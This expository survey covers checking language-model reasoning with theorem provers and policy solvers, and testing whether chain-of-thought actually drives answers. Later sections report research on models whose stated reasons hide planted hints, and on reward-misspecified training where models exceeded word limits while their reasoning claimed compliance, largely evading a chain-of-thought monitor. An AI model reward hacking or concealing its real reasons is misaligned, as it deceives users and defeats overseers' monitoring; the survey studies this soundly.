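1. A language model writes a proof tree in which each step names the statements it rests on, along with a verdict of "true", "false" or "uncertain".
2. A program turns each step into a small problem of its own, with the named statements as premises, and gives it to the theorem prover Prover9. It keeps the steps that Prover9 confirms and drops the others without counting them as wrong.
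3. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the statement, and then its negation, from the original premises and the confirmed steps. A verdict of "true" or "false" stands as it is.

The last stage addresses the models' tendency to take sound steps but stop too early. Prover9 confirmed 93 percent of their steps, yet on ProverQA the models answered "uncertain" to 47 percent of the questions that had a definite answer. Letting the prover complete the reasoning raised accuracy there from 65.0 to 78.8 percent.

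Across the four tests, the prover changed 378 of 4,085 verdicts. It turned 326 wrong answers into right ones and 19 right answers into wrong ones. Most of its mistakes came from contradictory formulas, which let it prove whatever conclusion it tried first. Such contradictions arose, for example, when a model translated "either … or" as allowing both.

The filter contributes less than the method's name suggests. The prover achieves most of the gain using only the original premises, without the model's steps. Filtering mainly keeps right answers from being turned wrong. When Canoğlu and Qara also let in unconfirmed steps, the number of such errors rose from 19 to 89.

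This accuracy comes without a guaranteed proof, because the prover can't overrule the model's verdict when it is "true" or "false". The share of steps the prover confirms gives some indication of how far to trust the verdict. On FOLIO, verdicts were right 87.4 percent of the time when the prover confirmed every step and 78.5 percent when it confirmed only some. Canoğlu and Qara recommend their own method for users who need accuracy, and translating the whole problem into logic for those who need a certificate.

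### Amazon's checks on chatbots

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered a hybrid checker to the public since August 2025. Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock Guardrails, compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. A language model first translates the policy into rules, which the company's experts can inspect, test and correct. When the chatbot answers a customer, several language models translate the question and answer into premises and claims, and a solver tests the claims against the rules.

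*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, Computer Aided Verification 2026) describes the system. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues posted an earlier version in November 2025. The paper's running example is a park's price list. Admission costs $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half of the price in credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but anyone who uses credits gets no more than 25 percent off. Tax adds 10 percent to whatever the visitor spends. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough, and the chatbot answers no.

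```
Without credits:   $37.50 less 40%, plus $10         = $32.50
                   with tax                          = $35.75

With 15 credits:   $37.50 less 25%, plus $10         = $38.125
                   $9 for credits + $23.125 in cash  = $32.125
                   with tax                          = $35.34
```

The chatbot is right only if the visitor doesn't use credits. The solver finds both cases, and the system reports the answer as "satisfiable", which means the policy neither proves it nor rules it out. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, judged the chatbot's answer correct.

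In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the company advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The announcement gives no test set or method, so it is unclear what the 99 percent is a percentage of. An and colleagues report a figure of similar size and define it. They call it soundness, but it is a measured rate, and the term doesn't have its logical meaning here:

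> soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

The system approved 10 wrong answers in 1,689 checks, so 99.4 percent of the checks ended without a false approval. An and colleagues chose this measure because companies with thousands of conversations a day want to know how often any request will end in a false approval. They acknowledge that it rewards a system for withholding approval, and a checker that rejected everything would score 100 percent. This system approved only 14.9 percent of the correct answers. Of the 179 answers it approved, 94.4 percent were correct, so about one approval in 18 was a mistake. That figure is more useful to a customer who has just received an approved answer.

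The figure also has a condition attached. Three language models translate each answer, and the system gives a verdict only if the translations are logically equivalent. Otherwise it reports that the translation is ambiguous. The table shows what happens without this condition, and how other methods did on the same questions:

| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) |
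|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations agree | 10 | 169 |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 27 | 317 |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 30 | 366 |
| LINC | 1 | 75 |
| Logic-LM | 33 | 210 |

With a single translation, the solver does about as well as a panel of language models that read the policy and vote. Most of the advantage in avoiding false approvals comes from requiring the translations to agree, which also eliminates almost half of the correct approvals. LINC is even more cautious, partly because it failed to process 696 of the 1,689 cases.

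Nobody had corrected the translated policies in that test. An and colleagues compared an automatic translation of an airline's refund policy with one that a person had spent several hours improving. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20. The test was small, and only about a third of the cases were new to the person who improved the translation.

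Many of the repairs involved exceptions. The airline's document begins by denying refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both into strict rules, so a passenger who was denied boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The library had the same problem with students who had lost a book, but here the system at least reported the conflict and named the two rules, so the person knew what to fix.

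Other translation errors produce no warning. In AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks*, an insurer's manual lists many kinds of driver to reject, including those with more than three chargeable accidents. The system correctly rejects one driver, citing a rule that a driver is acceptable "if and only if" he or she has at most two violations. Read literally, that rule accepts someone with four chargeable accidents and no violations. AWS says creating rules is a probabilistic process and strongly recommends editing the results.

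A verdict of "valid" also applies only to what the system translated into logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may judge the claim valid. It should list the fake note among the parts it did not translate, but a reader who looks only at the verdict will miss this.

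The chatbot can revise a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9 to 46 percent. The revisions mostly added conditions that the chatbot had left out. In the park's case, the chatbot could say that $35.40 is not enough without credits. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

In June 2026 AWS added a tool that rewrites the descriptions of a policy's variables so that translations disagree less often (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This should produce more verdicts, but it is less certain to produce better ones, because three models can also agree on a wrong reading.

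### Policies that no solver can read

Some policies depend on judgments that are hard to write as formulas. A company might want its chatbot to pass customers to a human once they have repeated an unresolved request three times, even if they word it differently each time. A program can easily count the repetitions, but recognising that two messages contain the same request takes a language model.

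Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, divide the work accordingly. SCOPE turns a policy into a Python program that puts narrow questions to a small language model and combines the answers. A simplified version for the example would be:

```
repeats = 0
for message in customer_messages:
    if ask("Does this repeat an unresolved request and add nothing new?"):
        repeats = repeats + 1
hand_over = (repeats >= 3)
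```

A stronger model writes the program and improves it in rounds, tracing each wrong verdict to either a badly worded question or the code that combines the answers. Other models then invent cases where the program is likely to depart from the policy, and the stronger model labels them by reading the policy in full.

Mazza and Levi tested this on four policies. With GPT-5.4 nano answering the questions, accuracy was between 78 and 87 percent, compared with 38 to 60 percent when the same model read the policy and judged directly. The verdicts were also more stable. In five runs of one task, two larger models that judged directly changed their verdict at least once on many cases, GPT-5.5 on 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 percent. SCOPE's program, run on two open-weight models, did so on 5 to 7 percent. Controllability requires this stability, because an editor can't tell what an edit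 did if the answers change by themselves.

SCOPE gives up the formal guarantee. Mazza and Levi say that a program's correctness depends on how the strong model interprets the policy, and that verifying such programs remains an open problem. The record shows which questions the program sent to the small model and what answers came back, but each answer is a label that a network produces without explanation, so it is still end-to-end prediction on a smaller scale.

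How much of a record SCOPE leaves depends on the model that answers its questions. Weaker models need more and simpler questions, so SCOPE splits the policy into parts they can handle. With the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, the search on one task ended with a single question that reworded the whole policy. Accuracy rose from 87 to 93 percent, but this left no intermediate answers to inspect. SCOPE selects programs for accuracy alone, so it keeps human-readable steps only as long as they help the model answer correctly.

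## Does the answer depend on the stated reasons?

A chain of thought explains an answer only if the answer depends on it. To test this, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

### Four possible structures

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, distinguish four ways in which a question, the written reasons and the answer can be connected:

```
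Chain:          question → reasons → answer

Common cause:   question → reasons
                question → answer

Both paths:     question → reasons → answer
                question ──────────→ answer

Isolation:      question → reasons
                answer as if from memory
```

In a chain, the network answers "no" because it has written that Rosa is a student. With a common cause, the question leads the network to "no", and the network writes the reasons separately. In isolation, the network behaves as if it had memorised the answer, so neither its reasons nor a misleading remark in the prompt affects the answer. Isolation is no better than a common cause for a clerk reading the record, because the reasons don't affect the answer in either case.

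Fu and colleagues used two tests to tell the structures apart. In one, they replaced a model's reasoning with random reasoning. In the other, they kept the reasoning and added a remark to the question, such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. They counted a significant fall in accuracy after either change as a causal link. They tested five ordinary language models and five reasoning models, each on six tasks, three in mathematics and three in logic.

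| Structure | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | 20% | 3% |
| Both paths | 23% | 30% |
| Isolation | 27% | 3% |

The structure can vary widely within one model. When GPT-4 was given random reasoning, its accuracy fell from 81.6 to 4.0 percent on three-digit multiplication, but only from 99.8 to 99.4 percent on nine-digit addition. The misleading remark lowered its accuracy on addition to 82.6 percent.

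The test cannot fully support the label "chain". DeepSeek-R1 receives this label on ProofWriter's logic questions, yet it still scored 79.3 percent with random reasoning, compared with 89.3 percent normally. The reasoning affected the score, but most of the correct answers did not depend on it. A model that ignores a misleading remark may also be answering directly from the rest of the question, not from its stated reasons.

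### Planted hints

Another test checks whether the stated reasons leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers plant a hint and select the cases where it changed the answer, as in Ferreira and colleagues' study of monitors. They then check whether the written reasons mention the hint.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B, and the reasons they gave never mentioned the pattern. When B was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent.

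Reasoning models did somewhat better. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In a similar study that year, Chua and Evans found rates of 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. The rate depends on the hints and the scoring as well as on the model.

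Researchers at Anthropic traced a model's internal computation as it answered a trigonometry problem. The prompt included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4, but it had got 0.8 by working backwards from 4.

The newest figures come from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026). Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. These models write their reasoning before a separate reply to the user, so Young searched both for words referring to the hint.

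| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88 percent of cases, while the reply did so in about 33 percent. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning mentioned it 93 percent of the time, but none of its 819 replies did. Someone who reads only the reply would therefore often miss the hint's influence.

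These numbers don't show that acknowledgment has risen from 25 or 39 percent to 88. Young's keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in ordinary reasoning, and a model can mention a hint without presenting it as the reason for its answer, but a keyword search also misses paraphrases. Young also counted every answer that matched the hint, including wrong answers the model might have given without the hint. None of the 12 models is a closed model such as Claude or Gemini.

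The type of hint mattered too. A professor's opinion went unmentioned in 2.4 percent of cases, but a visual pattern in 38 percent.

### Deleted and corrupted steps

Hints can reveal that a model omitted a reason, but they don't show whether the reasons it stated affect its answer. To test that, researchers alter the stated reasons. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them, inserted mistakes and replaced the text with dots. Models often reached the right answer anyway. Barez and colleagues give an example from this work in which a model still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was removed.

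A model may have relied on a stated reason even if its answer stays the same after someone deletes that reason. For example, if someone deletes the model's sentence "Rosa is a student", the model can work this out again from her enrolment. Barez and colleagues describe a similar effect inside networks, where one route to an answer takes over when researchers block another.

Even a solver can look unfaithful by this test. If staff members are also exempt from late fees and Rosa works at the library, deleting her enrolment doesn't change the answer, though the solver may well have used that fact in its proof. So before concluding that a proof tree played no part in producing the answer, a tester has to rule out another way to derive the same conclusion.

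A changed answer can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited chain of reasoning may be so unlike the model's normal writing that the model behaves unpredictably, whether or not it relied on the missing step.

The choice of cases also affects the result. Some researchers test only questions that the model originally got right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for the difference this makes. Let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if the original answer was correct:

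> score on correct cases − score on all cases = Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After an edit, its answer changes properly on 48 of those 60 and on 24 of the other 40. The score is 80 percent on the correct cases but 72 percent overall. The covariance between answering correctly and changing properly is 0.48 − 0.72 × 0.60 = 0.048, and dividing by 0.60 gives the 8-point difference. Pan and Pan's main experiment tested the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems. Counting only the correct cases raised the score by 7.4 points.

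### Causal mediation

A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasons, which then change the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate these effects by swapping chains between questions. They have the model write one chain for the plain question and another for the question with a hint. Then they measure the probability p that it gives the hinted answer under different combinations:

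```
direct effect    =  p(hinted question, plain chain)
                  − p(plain question,  plain chain)

indirect effect  =  p(plain question,  hinted chain)
                  − p(plain question,  plain chain)
```

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10 percent with the plain question and the plain chain. If adding the hint to the question but keeping the plain chain raises the probability to 30 percent, the direct effect is 20 points. If keeping the plain question but using the hinted chain raises it to 50 percent, the indirect effect is 40 points, and most of the hint's influence goes through the written reasons.

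Zaman and Srivastava applied this to chains that never mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Which effect was larger depended on the model and the task. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was an answer hidden in metadata, while the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option. For the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the chain made the hinted answer less likely.

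### Incomplete or unfaithful?

These results are part of a dispute that began when Barez and colleagues circulated a first version of their paper in 2025. Zaman and Srivastava replied that December, and the current version dates from November 2026. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance.** The steps make a difference. If "Rosa is a student" could become "Rosa is not a student" without changing the answer, the step is irrelevant.
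- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion comes from the reasons, and not from something like a hint that the reasons then justify.
- **Completeness.** The reasons disclose every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation.
- **Soundness.** The steps meet the relevant standards of reasoning, such as logic or law.

The last condition fits awkwardly, since a record of a bad inference can still be accurate. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strictly required, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

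They argue that researchers rely on chains of thought without checking any of this. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on the subject, dated April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain reflecting what the model actually did. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers in medicine and 14 of the 37 in autonomous systems.

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network computes many things in parallel, so any short account in words has to leave some out. In their experiments with small models, the hint test labelled at least 80 percent of chains unfaithful, but many of those chains passed other tests. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent. They also made the model unlearn individual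 steps. For one model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. But the unlearning test uses the answer the model gives without a chain, so it shows that the knowledge in a step matters but can't show whether the written step does.

Their most quoted figure is that models mention the hint up to 90 percent of the time with a larger budget, which here means more chains rather than longer chains. For each question, they collected many chains that ended in the hinted answer and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance was close to 90 percent for Gemma-3-4B but below 50 percent for the other two small models. Extra chains made little difference to any of the three when the hint was given through metadata or black squares.

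This is weak evidence about the chain that a user reads. If each chain had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 percent. A measure of "at least one" can't fall as chains are added, though Zaman and Srivastava take its steady rise as a sign of incompleteness. Their better argument is that the rise occurs with some hints and not others, which suggests that models can put some influences into words more readily than others. They also report that the language model they used to detect mentions had a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent, so many of the mentions it found were false and it missed most of the real ones.

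The mediation results are stronger. They show that a chain can help produce the answer even when it leaves out the hint, which is evidence that such chains are not pure rationalisation.

In a one-sentence answer, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but say that any notable degree of it is still a dangerous risk. Neither side thinks that all chains are faithful or that all are worthless, and both want researchers to use several tests. They still disagree partly because they define faithfulness differently. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to be complete, while Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness as a separate property.

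They also differ on what a reader should assume about an untested chain. Barez and colleagues would not accept it as an explanation until someone has checked it, while Zaman and Srivastava would not dismiss it just because it fails to mention a hint. Both positions are reasonable, but leaving out the hint is a serious omission for anyone deciding whether to trust an answer, because the test is designed so that the model would have answered differently without the hint. If a clerk's remark that "Rosa never pays" changed the answer, the library needs to know about the remark, even if much of the computation also went through the written reasons.

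Evidence from inside the network gives some support to both sides. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate concepts to identify those active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. Removing these shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer, while removing other concepts at random had almost no effect. So the reasoning engaged concepts that mattered to the answer, but those concepts did not always appear in the text of the chain.

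### Easy questions and hard ones

Task difficulty explains some of the conflicting results. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning chains that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or carry it through to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model carried the error through.

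| Model | School arithmetic | Exam knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's normal accuracy on the three tests was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent, so it relied more on its written steps when the questions were harder for it. The type of error also varied between tests, but that doesn't seem to explain the trend. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, Gemma carried the error through 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent in school arithmetic. Among exam subjects, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts.

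The exact rates are less certain. In a random sample of the hard reasoning problems, human annotators found that Gemma had carried the error through in 24 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent according to the automatic labels. The human figure was still higher than the rates in the other two tests. Jia and Mu also used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so Pan and Pan's warning applies. All three models are small, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on another model's long reasoning, doesn't follow the trend neatly.

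If the pattern holds for larger models, a chain of thought is least informative for questions like Rosa's. A current model can probably answer from the two rules without writing anything, so its explanation may have no effect on the answer. The same model's chain of thought is more likely to affect its answer in a tax case with 40 interacting rules. But as models improve, more questions will become easy enough to answer without one.

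### What training does

Training can strengthen or weaken the link between reasons and answer. QwQ-32B relies almost entirely on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and in Fu and colleagues' tests it had a chain structure on five of the six tasks. Three models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning each had a chain structure on only three tasks, no better than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model.

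Reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect if it rewards the wrong thing. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asked models to keep to a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while still reasoning in their chains of thought about how to stay within it. In two other tasks, one reward favoured a particular company's responses over equally good ones, and the other favoured code that passed some tests and failed others. When the trained models did what the reward favoured, another language model reading their chains recognised it only 18 percent of the time on average.

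In these cases the prompt shaped the reasons, while habits from training shaped the answer. Fu and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because thinking about the stated task helps a model earn a reward only if the reward is for doing that task.

Yan and Hewitt then had a language model infer from sample outputs what the reward favoured, and added that description to the prompts during training. The trained model began to mention the real aim in its chains of thought, and two measures of how well they revealed it rose by 24 and 42 points on average. This makes the stated reasons more informative, but the trained model still learns the unwanted behaviour.

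Training a model to write less can also remove useful information. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning. Another model rated its chains of thought from 0 to 4 on whether they were readable and contained all the necessary reasoning. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 rounds of training.

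To reverse this, they rewarded chains that say more about the answer. The model writes several chains and answers for each question, and each chain gets a score:

> score = log(probability of the answer after its own chain) − log(average probability of that answer after all the chains)

They divide the result by the length of the answer. The score is positive if an answer has a probability of 90 percent after its own chain but 30 percent on average across chains, and zero if every chain gives it 90 percent. Training with this reward recovered 56.3 percent of the lost rating on the science questions and kept 80.2 percent of the saving in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 23.6 percent of the lost rating.

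A high score doesn't guarantee faithfulness, although Anwar and colleagues report that the gains come with more faithful reasoning. A faithful chain can also score zero. If every chain about Rosa correctly leads to "no", no single chain gives more information about the answer than the others. And training can raise the score by changing what the model does instead of how much its chain reveals.

### Who chooses the premises?

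A system's design can partly enforce the dependence of answers on stated reasons, which training only encourages. In Selection-Inference, one module chooses sentences from the rule base, and another, which is not given the question, draws a conclusion from them. When Creswell and Shanahan replaced the facts for each science question with facts from another, Selection-Inference's accuracy fell from 72.4 to 9.4 percent, while a version of EntailmentWriter still got 23 percent right. Part of the gap arises because Selection-Inference can answer "unknown" instead of guessing.

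In ordinary chains, a step may depend on more than the statements that support it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures this by comparing how well a model predicts a step from the whole chain so far and from only the earlier steps needed to justify it. If including the rest of the chain makes "Rosa pays no late fees" much more likely, that step depends on something beyond its stated reasons. In Selection-Inference, the rest of the chain can't affect an inference directly.

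It can still affect the choice of sentences. The selection module also reads the question, so it may favour an answer before it chooses anything. Take the earlier case in which students who have lost a book do pay late fees, and Rosa has lost one. The module could then make either of these selections:

If it favours "no", the argument is that members who are students pay no late fees, and Rosa is both a member and a student, so she pays no late fees.

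If it favours "yes":
   Students who have lost a book pay late fees.
   Rosa is a student.
   Rosa has lost a book.
   → Rosa pays late fees.
```

Both conclusions follow from the selected sentences and depend on them. If someone removed "Rosa is a student" before the inference, neither would follow. But the record doesn't show why the module selected one set of sentences over the other. A hint in the question could have determined the selection, just as hints in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments influenced answers through chains that never mentioned them.

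The harm this does depends on the rule base. If the rules are consistent and have no exceptions, and every inference is valid, no selection can lead to a conclusion that the rule base doesn't entail. The library's original rules and facts alone don't support "Rosa pays late fees", so a module biased toward that conclusion couldn't produce it. The module could still miss the proof that she is exempt, which would make the answer "unknown". The danger is greater when rules have exceptions, when sources conflict, or when the inference module fills gaps with what it learned in training.

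The search is another possible source of bias, because the value function, which rates unfinished lines of reasoning, also takes the question as input. Creswell and Shanahan trained it to favor steps that are valid and lie on the shortest known route to the answer. This makes the search efficient, but the value function may also learn to favor premises that lead to a familiar kind of answer.

The experiments with missing or unrelated facts can't detect a biased selection, because the module had no adequate premises to choose from. A better test would use a rule base that seems to support both answers, add a hint to the question and check whether the selected sentences change. The library could also run the system twice, once looking for reasons why Rosa pays and once for reasons why she doesn't. If both runs succeed, a person has to decide which rule takes priority.

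### What a solver removes and what it leaves

A solver that receives the whole rule base isn't biased toward any answer. It can show that the two rules about Rosa conflict or, in a logic with exceptions, apply the one the library gave priority. If there are several proofs, the search order may determine which one the solver prints, but it doesn't change what the rules entail. The steps of the proof also contain no hidden inferences.

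However, the solver can use only the formulas it receives. In a hybrid system, a language model may receive the question before it translates the rules, and it could omit the lost-book rule because it already predicts the answer "no". The solver would then produce a valid proof that Rosa pays nothing. VeriCoT is more vulnerable to this problem because its language model looks for premises to support a sentence already in the chain.

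The library can reduce the risk by having its rules translated and checked before anyone asks about Rosa, as Amazon's customers can do with their policies. Then a preference for one answer in her case can't influence how the rules are translated, though it could still affect the translation of her question and record.

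## Does editing a sentence change the answer as it should?

If a library changes its rules to limit the fee exemption to full-time students, the answer for Rosa should change and the answer for Omar should stay the same. Researchers have tested edits of this kind on English proofs, checklists and whole policies.

### Corrections that last

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) provides the best early evidence that people can control a reasoner in English. Its system, TeachMe, builds on Entailer, which supports each answer with premises from the network's built-in knowledge. If the answer is wrong, the user finds the faulty premise and types a correction. TeachMe saves the correction in a memory and leaves the network unchanged.

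In one example, TeachMe answered that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replied that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe gave the same answer, but its proof now relied on a new false premise, that a magnet can attract copper. The user marked this premise as false, and the third answer was right. When a question about a copper pan followed, TeachMe retrieved the correction and answered correctly.

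For each new question, TeachMe does the following:

1. It searches the memory for up to five sentences that share words with the question.
2. It adds those sentences to the network's input.
3. For each possible answer, it makes the network write one proof starting from each retrieved sentence, and one proof with a free start.
4. It scores the proofs as Entailer does and picks the answer with the best one.

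TeachMe therefore always tries a proof that uses a retrieved correction, but the network's own scores decide whether that proof prevails.

Most of the feedback in the experiments was simulated. A program went through 4,957 school science questions and, whenever TeachMe answered incorrectly, stored the key fact that crowdworkers had written for that question. Accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 72.6 to 77.0 percent. On a second set of questions, about how one quantity affects another, it rose from 73.6 to 75.9 percent. Both results were within about a percentage point of what TeachMe achieved with the key fact for every training question, although the program had supplied facts for only 25 to 30 percent of those questions.

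Eight people from the researchers' own organisation also tried TeachMe. Each corrected its answers to five questions, which took 19 minutes on average, and its accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38 to 55 percent. The conditions were favourable because all the questions were based on five facts that TeachMe was known to handle poorly.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong after the simulated feedback. For 27 of them, the right fact was in the memory, but the word search missed it, so it never reached the network. A system with a library of only 20 rules could avoid this by giving the network all of them every time.

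### Editing a checklist, a query or a trace

An average gain doesn't show whether each correction changed the answer as it should. Measuring that requires knowing what the new answer should be, so *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which a fixed function computes the decision from an intermediate record. In chemistry grading, for example, the record is a rubric of true-or-false items, and the grade is the number marked true. Changing one item from true to false should lower a grade of 7 to 6.

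The model first writes a record and a decision. If the record is right, the researchers plant an error in it, and if it is wrong, they replace it with the correct one. They put the edited record at the start of the model's reply, leave the original question in place and let the model write only the decision. Here is one of their examples with code:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2

Call: f(3)

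Trace written by the model:   x = 3, y = 4    →  answer 8
Trace after the edit:         x = 3, y = 7    →  answer should be 14
```

The first main score, agreement before the edit, is the share of cases in which the model's decision matches the function's output for the model's own record. The second, agreement before and after, is the share in which this holds and the new decision also matches the function's output for the edited record. The table shows both scores, along with agreement after the edit on its own, as percentages averaged over all 12 models.

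| Task | Record that was edited | Before | After | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| Fact-checking claims | Checklist of sub-questions | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| Checking claims against a table | Query | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| Predicting a program's output | Trace of variables | 46 | 30 | 23 |

Somov and colleagues found an average gap of around 18 to 23 points between the first score and the last on three of the four tasks. Over all 12 models, the gap for fact-checking is nearer 24. They conclude that such records influence models as context, but that models don't reliably base their decisions on them.

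The gap overstates the damage from editing. The last score can't exceed the first, so some gap appears whenever a model makes occasional mistakes both before and after the edit. On the grading task, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the edited rubric more often than with its own (77 percent of the time versus 70 percent), yet it still has a gap of 6 points. The middle column is closer to what an editor would experience, and it shows that an edited trace led to the right new answer only 30 percent of the time.

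The code results are worst for the most capable model. Qwen3-235B's answers agreed with the trace 74 percent of the time before the edit, but only 16 percent of the time both before and after it. The smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, agreed both times in 26 percent of cases. The most capable model probably does worst because it can work out the result from the code without the trace. Grading is different because the score depends on the rubric, and there Qwen3-32B followed edited records 86 percent of the time.

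Perhaps the models should not have followed the edited trace, since the function really does return 8 and a programmer hunting for a bug would want that answer. In the library, changing "Rosa is a student" to "Rosa is not a student" creates the same kind of conflict, because her enrolment still implies the old conclusion. But if the rule itself is changed, nothing else in the rule base contradicts the edit. *Breaking the Chain* therefore tests a more demanding kind of control than the library needs for most changes.

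Still, uncertainty about which source had priority does not fully explain the models' behavior. A further test used a prompt stating that the record might have been altered and should override the original question. With the most emphatic wording, Qwen3-32B's combined score on fact-checking rose from 50 to 76 percent, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 31 to 21 percent, and Qwen3-235B's score on code fell from 16 to 14 percent.

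Somov and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of the Qwen 3 models so that all 12 models would work the same way. The results therefore provide little evidence about reasoning models. Extra reasoning might help a model apply an edited rubric correctly, but it might also give the model more chance to recompute the answer and discard the edit.

### Why corrections do worse than planted errors

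People mostly edit a record to correct it, but on grading, table claims and code, most models followed planted errors more often than corrections. In fact-checking, the two rates were closer to equal.

The way the experiment sorts its cases suggests a possible cause, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. The researchers could correct a record only where the model had got it wrong. Whatever misled the model was still in the question, and it now conflicted with the correction. These were probably also the harder cases. Planted errors, by contrast, went into records the model had written correctly, so it had already handled those questions. If a network wrongly counts Rosa as a student because her file contains the word "enrolled", correcting one line of its reasoning doesn't remove that word from the file.

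In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) ran a related test on three newer models, all with reasoning switched on. They gave the models 69 bankruptcy cases and asked for the smallest value of property that must remain available to creditors. The original benchmark supplies intermediate amounts as solved steps, and some of them are too low. Xiao and Cai ran each case with those amounts, with corrected amounts and with none.

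| Model | Original amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 of 69 | 68 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 of 69 | 68 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 of 69 | 64 of 69 | 69 of 69 |

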